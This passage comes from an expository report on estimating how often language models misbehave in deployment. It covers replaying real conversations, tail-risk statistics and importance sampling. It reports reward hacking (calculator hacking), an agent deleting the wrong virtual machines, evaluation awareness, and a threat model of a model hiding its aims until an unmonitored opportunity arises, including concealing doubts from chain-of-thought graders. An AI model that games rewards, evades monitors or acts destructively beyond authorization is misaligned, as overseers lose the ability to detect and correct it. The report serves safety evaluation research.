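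Three models are very few for estimating two unknowns, and the line's forecasts can be far off outside the range of the earlier scores. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, the three models failed 11.4%, 16.3% and 7.7% of the prompts, which gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.8. GPT-5.4 failed none. The logarithm of zero doesn't exist, so the researchers added half a failure to every count. The line then forecast 0.7 failures per 100,000, while the real rate was 11.4 and the simulation forecast was 12.0. For extremism, all three earlier models had zero failures, so there was almost nothing to fit the line to. It forecast 0.1, while the real rate was 4.6 and the simulation forecast was 1.3.

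The line did better than simulation on harassment, where it predicted 47.6 against a real rate of 63.4, and slightly better on violence and self-harm. Simulation did better on the other six behaviors. In the sign-flip test, 24 of the 512 possible combinations of signs favored simulation at least as much as the observed result did, so $p = 0.047$.

That result is weaker evidence than the p-value suggests. The forecasts that the team filed before the release gave $p = 0.13$ and did not beat either rival at the usual 5% level. The improved ones filed in April gave $p = 0.006$. After seeing the outcomes, the team found a mistake in its calculation of the Challenging Prompts estimates. Correcting it improved the rival forecasts and raised the p-value to 0.047, so there is no sign that the correction was self-serving. But as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, a comparison cannot confirm a hypothesis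 if its inputs changed after the researchers saw the outcomes.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic and acted as though it had performed a search. OpenAI classes this as *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Calculator hacking was the only significant new form of misalignment that OpenAI found in the ChatGPT traffic it studied, and the automated audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have found it before release.

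This is encouraging because the old model's conversations contained no examples to copy, and the new model produced the behavior when it answered ordinary messages. But the success was retrospective and calculator hacking was fairly common, so it is only weak evidence that an audit would detect something subtler. The third preregistered hypothesis has the same limitation. The audit found no new misbehavior in GPT-5.4's real traffic, but to draw a conclusion about rates, the researchers had to assume that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times in the sample.

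The study's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking. Simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, a small fraction of GPT-5.2's 11.0, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues say errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any gap between that simulated rate and the real one must come from the simulation itself or from chance, because the model and the users are the same. The total error then splits into two factors:

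$$\frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_c(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_c(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{different conversations}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r_c(5.4)}}_{\text{unrealistic simulation}}$$

The factors can partly cancel when one raises the forecast and the other lowers it. For the largest errors, including calculator hacking, most of the gap came from the unrealistic simulation. A perfectly realistic simulation would have cut the worst error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they generated replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since corrected. It may have especially affected calculator hacking, which depends on how the model uses a live browser.

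Harassment shows a steadier kind of error. The simulated rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Simulation was too low both times. One possible repair is to keep only the simulated change and apply it to the old model's real rate:

$$\hat r_c(X) = r_c(Y) \times \frac{r_c(X \to Y)}{r_c(Y \to Y)}$$

For harassment this gives 54.4, much closer to 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. But across the nine behaviors with published figures, it brings the GPT-5.4 forecast closer to the real rate for four, moves it further away for four, and leaves one unchanged.

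Small counts also limit the forecasts' precision. The forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 for extremism is probably based on two or three flagged replies, since GPT-5.2's deployment supplied only about 200,000 conversations. One more or one fewer flagged reply would have changed the forecast by a third or more.

### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

A second argument for replaying real conversations is that models often recognize when they are being tested, which OpenAI calls *evaluation awareness*. A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test will produce misleadingly low failure rates.

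Williams and colleagues gave a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, whether they involved coding, mathematics or temptations to misbehave. It also labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests. The model's reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabeled came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

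A model may be able to spot a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted, so the researchers also used a model to search the chain of thought for *metagaming*, which means reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work. It appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of alignment tests. Explicit statements that the model was undergoing an alignment test appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

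This is the strongest evidence in the method's favor, and it doesn't depend on the disputed forecasts. However, the model under test was GPT-5.2 answering GPT-5.2's own users, so the result does not show whether a more capable model would notice that somebody else had written its earlier replies. Low awareness also doesn't always mean that a simulation is realistic. A commenter on Williams and colleagues' forum announcement suggested that models become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since they last looked at it. Such errors and changes happen in real use too, and the commenter thought this explained why awareness was slightly lower in simulations without realistic tools than in real use.

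### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

A model can reply in a chat using only the conversation, but a coding agent also needs files and outside services, which may have changed or disappeared since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast, such as deleted data or leaked secrets.

OpenAI's answer is to have another model invent the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees using Codex, sampled from the runs for which they had a complete copy of the code. They replayed the runs with GPT-5.5 and gave the model that played the tools four kinds of help:

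- the original run, so that an identical command could return an identical result, including any failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually execute commands that needed no outside connection
- a database of past commands and the responses they received
- read-only access to some network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the same prefix with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation had no help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four kinds of help. A rate of 50% would mean that GPT-5.4 could not tell the endings apart.

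The near-perfect score depends on the judge. The researchers alternately improved the simulator and the judge's instructions over eight rounds, which makes the test fair but ties the result to one judge. In the later system cards described below, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and picked the simulated ending 42% and 42.6% of the time. Those tests used different models and tasks, so the drop is hard to interpret, but a judge that picks the real ending about 58% of the time is finding some difference.

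Realistic replays are useful for forecasting only if they produce the right failure rates. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's coding runs with GPT-5.4 itself, the misbehavior rates were "just about" within the margin of error of the real ones. The same simulation forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has included simulated rates in its system cards since GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations and warned that the results were imperfect because both usage and its own processing drift over time. The GPT-5.5 card also covers replaying internal coding work.

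The GPT-5.5 forecasts can't be fairly checked against real rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the simulation had changed too much in the meantime for a meaningful comparison, and that OpenAI will prioritize validation in future. Checking forecasts against outcomes is the last of the method's five steps, and OpenAI did not do it for GPT-5.5, its first opportunity after GPT-5.4.

The GPT-5.6 card gives more detail than earlier cards. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, and compared the results with a simulation of GPT-5.5. It forecast about the same amount of disallowed content overall. Only two changes in disallowed content were statistically significant: sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and disallowed replies about mental health fell by about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. The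 test used a 10% threshold and did not correct for the number of behaviors, so with 20 behaviors one or two could pass by chance. OpenAI judged that the increase in sexual content did not materially change the model's risk.

OpenAI also used GPT-5.5 to replay its own conversations, to see how realistic the simulation had become. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but several of the errors for misaligned behavior were too large to explain by chance.

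Outsiders can't use the published rates to track changes from one model to the next. GPT-5.4's real rate for harassment was 63.4 per 100,000, and the forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6, about a seventh as high. For disallowed replies about mental health, GPT-5.4's real rate was 5.2 per 100,000, and the simulated rate for its successor GPT-5.5 was about 30, roughly six times as high. Changes to the simulation, the graders or the policies probably explain much of both differences.

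The forecast for internal coding fared better. OpenAI classifies misbehavior there by severity, and level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored its employees' real use of the model, it found increases of similar size. In one case, a user authorized the deletion of three virtual machines, and when the model could not find them, it wiped three others. However, the forecast was not made entirely in advance, because some of the conversations it used came from employees' use of a nearly finished GPT-5.6 Sol.

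OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with counts this small the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Less severe flags also fell, from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%, but flags for searching for credentials increased.

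Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI points out that the comparison with the original traffic is unreliable because that traffic came from several models, and it found nearly identical rates of metagaming in real and simulated use. When it removed every task in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags. This check misses any suspicions that Astra didn't write down. OpenAI's preferred evidence of realism, the 42.6% win rate, also relies on the judgment of GPT-5.6 Sol, which may miss clues that Astra notices.

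Unlike the GPT-5.6 card, the Astra card gives no forecast for ChatGPT users in its sections on disallowed content and alignment. OpenAI describes the coding results as a signal about internal use, not a direct measure of safety for customers. The Astra card's change log, which runs to September 29, 2026, lists no later comparison between Astra's forecast and its real rate.

### Other developers and outside critics

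So far, only OpenAI seems to have published forecasts of this kind. Anthropic's sycophancy test also replays prefixes, but only from conversations in which earlier models had failed, so its results resemble those from Challenging Prompts and don't forecast a rate. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed public conversations on 15 models from four laboratories. They used an OpenAI model to judge the replies and acknowledge that it may have favored OpenAI's models.

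Outside writers have mostly discussed what the simulations show about particular models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed the GPT-5.5 system card in *GPT 5.5* (2026) and found its graph of the coding results hard to read. He considered whether the model's greater willingness to act might explain its higher rate of misaligned actions, but concluded that the result still counts as backsliding. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* cites the simulations as evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol oversteps its instructions far more than GPT-5.5. Both pieces treat the method as credible.

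The LessWrong essay *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) argues that some of the model's "better aligned" behavior, which OpenAI presents as reassuring, may be a warning sign. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator quoted in Transformer, said that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment, given how often the model voiced awareness of being evaluated. In Apollo's tests, it did so in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. In OpenAI's simulation, it did so in 9.6%, so the objection applies less strongly there.

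A more serious problem for the simulation is that its graders read the chain of thought. The grader for fabricated facts, for example, looks for a model presenting something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not. If a new model stopped writing down its doubts, its measured rate would fall even if it fabricated just as much. OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information, so flags could have fallen partly because Astra reveals less in its reasoning. Checking the forecast against real use would not reveal this, because the same graders would miss the same failures in both the simulation and real use.

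## Serious misbehavior in situations that seldom occur

A developer might replay 100,000 real conversations and find no case in which the model helped someone build a weapon. This doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is $r$ and replies are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $N$ replies is $(1-r)^N$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves reasonably possible:

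$$(1-r)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If 100,000 replies contain no serious misbehavior, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per 100,000. At that rate, a product that gives 100 million replies a day would produce about 3,000 failures a day. To rule out rates above 1 in 10 million, the developer would need about 30 million replies without a failure.

The limit is higher if a problem must appear several times before the search detects it. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real conversations for new kinds of misbehavior. If no cases appeared in that many conversations, the formula would rule out rates above about 0.4 per 100,000, but the researchers could rule out only rates above 2.86. They assumed the audit would reliably detect a behavior only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviors. At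 2.86 per 100,000, a behavior would appear about 20 times on average and would have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Across ten such behaviors, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

OpenAI says that Deployment Simulation can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain no cases 37% of the time. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, a developer needs around 100 cases, which would take about 20 million messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it.

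### Oversampling and correction

Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could sample risky situations more often than they occur and then correct for the oversampling. In the invented example, crisis conversations make up 0.1% of responses, and the model fails in 2% of them. A uniform sample of 10,000 responses would contain about 10 crisis responses. If the sample contains 10, the chance that none is a failure is 82%, and the estimated failure rate in crisis conversations would then be zero. If one is a failure, the estimate is 10%, five times the true rate.

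Suppose the developer instead draws 5,000 responses from crisis conversations. About 100 of them will be failures, which gives a rate of 2%, accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points. Multiplying that rate by crisis conversations' 0.1% share gives their contribution to the overall rate, which is 2.0 failures per 100,000 responses, give or take 0.4. The calculation is the same as combining test results with usage shares, but with real conversations in place of test prompts. Without this weighting, the 5,000 crisis responses would dominate the sample and push the overall rate above 1%.

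Oversampling one type of traffic, such as crisis conversations, improves the estimate for that type but can make the estimate of the overall rate worse. If the other 5,000 responses come from the remaining traffic in its usual proportions, only about 245 are from coding agents, which produce more than half of all failures, and there is a 78% chance that none of those 245 is a failure. The true overall rate is 7.85 per 100,000, and the standard error of the estimate would be about 11 per 100,000, compared with about 9 for the uniform sample.

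The correction also requires an accurate value of $w_k$, which is hardest to estimate for rare types. If a usage analysis tool overstates the crisis share, the estimated crisis contribution will be too high by the same factor.

The developer must also be able to find crisis conversations before grading the replies. If they make up 0.1% of the total, collecting 5,000 of them means screening about 5 million responses. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), which studies simpler models that sort items into categories, explains that the ideal sampling plan would concentrate on the items the model gets wrong, but nobody knows which those are until someone labels them.

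A classifier that needs little compute can do the screening, and its false alarms need not bias the result. If it catches every crisis response but also flags 1% of the others, only about one in eleven flagged responses is a real crisis. The developer can treat "flagged" as the context type, draw 5,000 flagged responses, and weight the result by the flagged share of traffic, about 1.1%. The estimated crisis contribution is still about 2.0 per 100,000 on average, but it is based on 9 failures instead of 100. If the classifier also misses some crisis responses, those stay in the unflagged group, so the developer has to sample that group too.

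Oversampling can't help with a type of situation that nobody has thought of, because there is nothing to screen for.

### Weighting failures by their severity

The case for drawing 5,000 crisis responses depends on how much harm each failure does. Let $h_k$ be the average harm from one failure of type $k$, in whatever unit the assessor chooses. The expected harm per response is

$$H = \sum_k w_k\, r_k\, h_k$$

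Suppose a failure in an everyday conversation does 1 unit of harm, a coding agent's failure does 10, and a failure in a conversation with someone in crisis does 1,000.

| Context type | Failures per 100,000 responses | Harm per failure | Harm per 100,000 responses | Share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | under 0.1% |
| Coding agents | 4.9 | 10 | 49 | 2% |
| Conversations with people in crisis | 2.0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 98% |

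Crisis conversations account for a quarter of the failures but nearly all of the harm. If a crisis failure is more than about 2.5 times as harmful as a coding failure, halving the failure rate in crisis conversations prevents more harm than halving it in coding conversations.

Severity also changes how many responses the developer should sample from each kind of use. To estimate total harm as precisely as possible from 10,000 responses, the developer should draw about 8,800 from crisis conversations, 1,000 from coding agents and 200 from everyday questions. To estimate the failure rate without accounting for severity, the developer should draw only about 300 from crisis conversations.

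A far rarer type can dominate the expected harm. Suppose that one response in 10 million comes from an agent working unattended on the control system of a power grid, that 1% of those responses are failures, and that each failure does 100 million units of harm. The overall failure rate rises from 7.85 to 7.8501 per 100,000, too small a change for any practical sample to detect. The expected harm rises by 10,000 units per 100,000 responses, about five times the combined total from the other three types. A uniform sample of a million responses would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including any of these failures.

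The figure of 10,000 units comes from multiplying three guesses. If each could be ten times too high or too low, the true value could be anywhere from 10 units to 10 million. A developer can therefore use severity weighting to choose which situations to study more closely, but not to get a reliable total for the rarest ones. Adding up the weighted harms also assumes that a tiny chance of disaster can be equivalent to a steady flow of small harms. Someone who rejects that assumption, perhaps because a society can't recover from some disasters, would set a separate limit on the chance of disaster instead of including it in the sum.

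### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Jones and colleagues look for information in replies that contain no failures. Two queries may both get a refusal when a tester tries each once, although one would get a harmful answer once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion. The researchers call this underlying chance the query's *elicitation probability*. For a query $x$, it is

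$$p(x) = \Pr_{o \sim M(x)}\big[B(o) = 1\big]$$

where $o$ is a reply drawn from the model $M$, and $B(o)$ is 1 if the reply shows the behavior. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will contain more extreme ones.

To forecast how extreme, the researchers use *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each elicitation probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ does. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above a level $s$ is close to a straight line when $s$ is high:

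$$\log \Pr[\psi > s] \approx a s + b$$

They estimate $a$ and $b$ from the ten highest scores in the test. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Putting $1/n$ on the left-hand side and solving gives

$$s_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q(n) = e^{-e^{-s_n}}$$

Since $a$ is negative, $s_n$ grows with $n$. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log Q(n)$ by the same factor.

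Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-4}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-3}$. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor for each further tenfold increase in queries gives $10^{-2.25}$, or about 0.6%, for one query in 10,000 and $10^{-1.69}$, or about 2%, for one in 100,000. Trying each test query once would probably have produced no misbehavior, yet the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to elicit it about once in 50 tries.

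Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities: the elicitation probability of the worst query, the share of queries above a threshold, and the *aggregate risk*, which is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each of $n$ queries once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - p(x_i)\big)$$

The aggregate risk of serious misbehavior can be high even if no single query is likely to cause it. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behavior, the chance that it happens at least once is 63%.

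For the main experiments, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet they had tuned to be helpful without refusing. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same set of forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

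A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more dangerous because they can make an unsafe model look safe. The gap between the methods was larger when estimating the share of queries above a threshold, where the average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude for the extreme-value method and 3.7 for the bell curve.

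Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, because the researchers could calculate that chance without sampling any replies. But a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword in each reply. The forecasts of whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its tries were correct 75% of the time.

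The researchers also tested whether customers' instructions could lead a model to seek power, avoid being shut down, or copy itself elsewhere. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the model multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer. Extreme-value forecasts of the worst case were again more accurate than forecasts based on a bell curve. The researchers caution that a model may choose differently in open-ended work than on a multiple-choice question.

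All the forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in deployment. To meet this condition, Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage or a small trial release, which makes their method a natural extension of usage weighting. The assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model or customers use it in new ways. The largest deployment they checked was about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas popular models answer billions of queries a day.

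The method also assumes that the worst queries in deployment are more extreme versions of the worst queries in the test. When persuasive wording causes the misbehavior, the elicitation probability probably rises smoothly as the wording gets more persuasive, and researchers can estimate the trend from ten high scores. But if a model misbehaves only under a specific condition, such as having a working password to a bank's servers, they can't use scores from queries without that condition to predict what the model does when it holds.

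### Estimating the chance of a rare reply

Forecasts like these need elicitation probabilities, and measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 by repeated sampling takes tens of thousands of replies to a single query. *Importance sampling* reduces this number by drawing replies from a different model that misbehaves more often, then correcting for the difference between the two models. The idea is the same as in oversampling crisis conversations, but applied to replies instead of contexts.

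Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, build the misbehaving model by steering the original. They compare the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, take the average difference, and add it back while the model is writing. They then draw $k$ replies $x_1, \dots, x_k$ to a context $c$ from the steered model $q$ and weight each by how much likelier it was under the original model $p$:

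$$\hat Q(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\, h(x_i; c)$$

Here $h$ is 1 if a judge, another model, labels the reply as harmful, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the steered model does so half the time. Suppose also that the steered model is 5,000 times as likely as the original to give any particular harmful reply. In 500 tries, the steered model gives about 250 harmful replies. Each one counts as 1/5,000, so the estimate is $250 \div 5{,}000 \div 500$, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred replies from the original model would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time.

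Steering too hard makes the steered model so different from the original that a few replies with huge weights dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by blending the two models' predictions, or by having the steered model write only the first few words of a reply and the original model write the rest.

Testing a model with a single reply per request can miss most of the requests that it sometimes answers harmfully. In one test, five open-weight models received 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to get around their safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply. When it wrote 10,000 varied replies to each, 74% got at least one harmful reply. The rise was similar for Qwen2.5-7B, from 1.6% to 64%, and smaller for Olmo-3-7B, from 0.3% to 18%. Estimates from importance sampling with 1,000 replies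 mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies, and overall the method needed a tenth to a twentieth as many replies.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the probabilities. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to make it more persuasive. Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful reply to one request about spreading xenophobia about once in 5,000 tries with the original wording and 45% of the time with the worst rewording. A conditional rate for requests of this kind therefore depends heavily on how people phrase them, which can't be learned from 313 hand-picked requests.

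Angell and colleagues used the method to accurately forecast the worst query in a set the model hadn't yet seen. But they randomly assigned 30% of the reworded requests to the test and 70% to the simulated deployment, so nearly every request would have had rewordings in both. Forecasting the risk from entirely new requests would be harder.

The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. The steered model must also fail in roughly the same ways as the original. If the original has a rare kind of failure that steering doesn't encourage, 500 replies may include no example of it, and the estimate will be too low with no sign of the error. The researchers could check their results only where ordinary sampling also worked. Some of their estimates were as low as 5 in a trillion, which 10,000 ordinary replies can't confirm. *Weighted Ensemble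 Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses no steered model. It samples from the original and periodically shifts sampling toward partly written replies whose internal signals suggest that a rare failure is coming.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that requires only the ability to send prompts and read the replies. It converts random numbers into short prompts using a small open-weight model's numerical map of its vocabulary. Because the researchers know the distribution of the numbers, they know the distribution of the prompts. They then move toward more severe behavior in steps. At each step, they score 1,000 replies, keep the most severe tenth, and make small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts to get a new group whose replies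 are at least as severe.

One run measured how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write more than 6,000 tokens in reply to such prompts. A tenth of the first group exceeded 492 tokens. A tenth of the next group exceeded 1,022, and a tenth of the one after that exceeded 2,243. In the last group, about 23% reached 6,000. Multiplying the four shares gives the probability:

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.233 \approx 2.3 \times 10^{-4}$$

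The run used 3,700 prompts. Drawing the same number directly would have produced fewer than one such reply on average. Eshra and colleagues also sampled directly in four cases, and the average results agreed, but they haven't validated the method for much rarer events.

The paper covers very long and very repetitive replies, which waste computing resources. Its prompts are strings of loosely related tokens, not requests that anyone would send, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude. Changing the small model that generates the prompts moved some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues state that their figures do not estimate how common the behavior is in deployment. To estimate the conditional rate for a real context type, the method would need prompts drawn from a realistic distribution of that type.

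### The argument from rare opportunities

Each of these methods needs a stock of situations to sample from. A more basic objection to usage weighting is that the most dangerous situations may be absent from that stock, and that a dangerous model would behave well in all the others. The argument has four premises:

1. A model could have aims that its developer would reject, and could understand that the developer will retrain it or shut it down if it reveals them.
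2. Such a model would behave well whenever misbehaving would gain it little or would probably get it caught, which covers almost every ordinary conversation.
3. Situations in which it could gain a lot and probably escape notice are very rare. One example is an unmonitored task with access to the computers that train its successor.
4. A usage-weighted rate gives each situation a weight equal to its share of use, so these opportunities count for almost nothing, and a sample of ordinary use will probably contain none.

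The model's usage-weighted rate would therefore be low whether or not it had such aims, so a low rate is almost no evidence that it lacks them.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has hidden aims, that a model with such aims would act on them at every opportunity, and that one response in 10 million is an opportunity. A sample of a million responses with no misbehavior should lower the reviewer's estimate only to 9.1%. A clean sample of 30 million would lower it to about 0.5%, but few developers could replay that many conversations before a release. Monitoring real use after the release would reach 30 million responses quickly, but by then the model would have had about three opportunities to act on any hidden aims.

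The argument doesn't show that any model has hidden aims, and a reviewer who considers such aims extremely unlikely will not be troubled that the sample reveals little about them. The evidence that models take oversight into account is stronger. Williams and colleagues used a monitor to rate, from 0 to 100, how much GPT-5.2's reasoning about graders or monitors affected its decisions. The average rating was about 50 in tests for scheming, which means covertly working against the developer, and 0.08 in real conversations. This shows that the model takes oversight into account where it expects scrutiny, but not that it would behave worse without oversight.

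A model with bad aims would behave well everywhere else only if it could tell a real opportunity from a trap every time. A less skilled model would sometimes misbehave in ordinary traffic, which offers many chances to catch it. A model that misbehaved once in 100,000 responses would do so about seven times in 700,000. A grader written for that behavior could flag all seven cases, but the audit for unknown behaviors, which the researchers trusted only when there were at least ten cases, would have a 17% chance of seeing that many. Usage sampling is therefore better at catching clumsy misconduct than skilled deception, and it works better still if someone has guessed what the misconduct will look like.

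At 100 million responses a day, an opportunity for serious misbehavior that arises once in 10 million responses arises ten times a day. This makes the rarity of such opportunities more worrying, because the developer's sample misses opportunities that the model gets every day.

The argument also applies only to deliberate concealment. A coding agent that carelessly wipes the wrong virtual machines isn't waiting for a rare opportunity, and OpenAI's simulation of internal coding predicted an increase in severe actions of that kind.

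### What stress tests add

Defenders of usage weighting can reply that nobody proposes to use it alone. Testers can also stage rare opportunities to misbehave, for example by giving a model a password and telling it that monitoring is off. They would learn more about how the model behaves in this situation from 500 staged cases than from 500 million ordinary conversations that contain 50 such opportunities.

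Stress tests estimate $r_k$ for a situation the testers chose, but not its share of use, $w_k$. Eshra and colleagues similarly criticize automated searches for failures because they find where and how a model fails but not how probable the failure is. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss others by looking in the wrong place.

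Not knowing how often a situation occurs matters more for some decisions than for others. If a staged test shows that a model will sabotage the training of its successor, the developer can deny the model access to that training without knowing whether the opportunity would arise once a month or once a decade. Frequency matters more for moderate harms, where the developer has to choose which of many problems to fix. Usage-weighted rates are also most reliable for these harms.

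A stress test that finds no misbehavior is harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 could identify almost every transcript from a conventional test as a test, so a model with hidden aims might behave well in a staged opportunity because it recognizes the staging. Finding no misbehavior in ordinary use doesn't rule out a model that behaves well until a real opportunity arises either, because ordinary use seldom provides one.

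A developer could narrow the gap by combining them. It could search its logs for real sessions in which an agent had unusual access, oversample those, and replay them with simulated tools. The candidate model might not believe the replays are real, though. A commenter on the forum announcement by Williams and colleagues asked whether the conversations that make models suspicious overlap with those that matter most for safety. The overall figures are too coarse to settle this. If one conversation in 10,000 were high-stakes and the model's reasoning showed suspicion of a test in every one of them, the overall rate of such reasoning would rise by only 0.01 percentage points, and the measured rate in real use is 0.12%. The developer would need to measure suspicion within the high-stakes conversations alone.

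Some opportunities for misbehavior also leave a record, so a company can count them without sampling. Permission logs, for example, show how often an agent receives access to a critical system. Suppose that agents get such access 40 times a month and that the model does nothing harmful in 300 staged sessions. The rate of harmful behavior could still be as high as 1%, or nearly five incidents a year. With 30,000 harmless sessions, the upper limit would fall to about one incident in 20 years. Both limits assume that the model behaves the same way in staged sessions as in real ones, and running more staged sessions can't test that assumption.

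## When future use differs from today's use

Usage weights come from past conversations, but a developer about to release a model wants to know how often it will misbehave in future ones. OpenAI based its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on what people had been asking GPT-5.2. If the mix of requests to GPT-5.4 had been very different, even a perfectly realistic simulation would have given the wrong rates.

### What old conversations cost a forecast

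The *prefix-distribution error* is the part of a forecast's error that comes from using the old model's conversations. Williams and colleagues found that for GPT-5.4 this error was at most a factor of about 2.5, and that the unrealistic simulation caused the larger errors.

A factor of 2.5 still matters to a developer, because a forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 responses could mean a real rate of 4 or 25. The test was also mild. The GPT-5.2 conversations ran from December 11, 2025 to January 31, 2026 and the GPT-5.4 conversations from March 12 to 26, so their midpoints are only about ten weeks apart. Both samples come from the same chat product and leave out coding agents. The study plan set the measurement window at 7 to 21 days after the release, which gave users little time to discover what the new model was good for. The researchers warn that their results are not evidence that the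 method would still work after a sudden, large jump in what models can do.

The mix of uses also changes while a model is deployed, which may be one reason the typical behavior's rate varied more within a deployment than between adjacent ones. Williams and colleagues sampled prefixes from the whole of each earlier deployment, which protects against seasonal swings, but they later concluded that the most recent weeks might have worked better.

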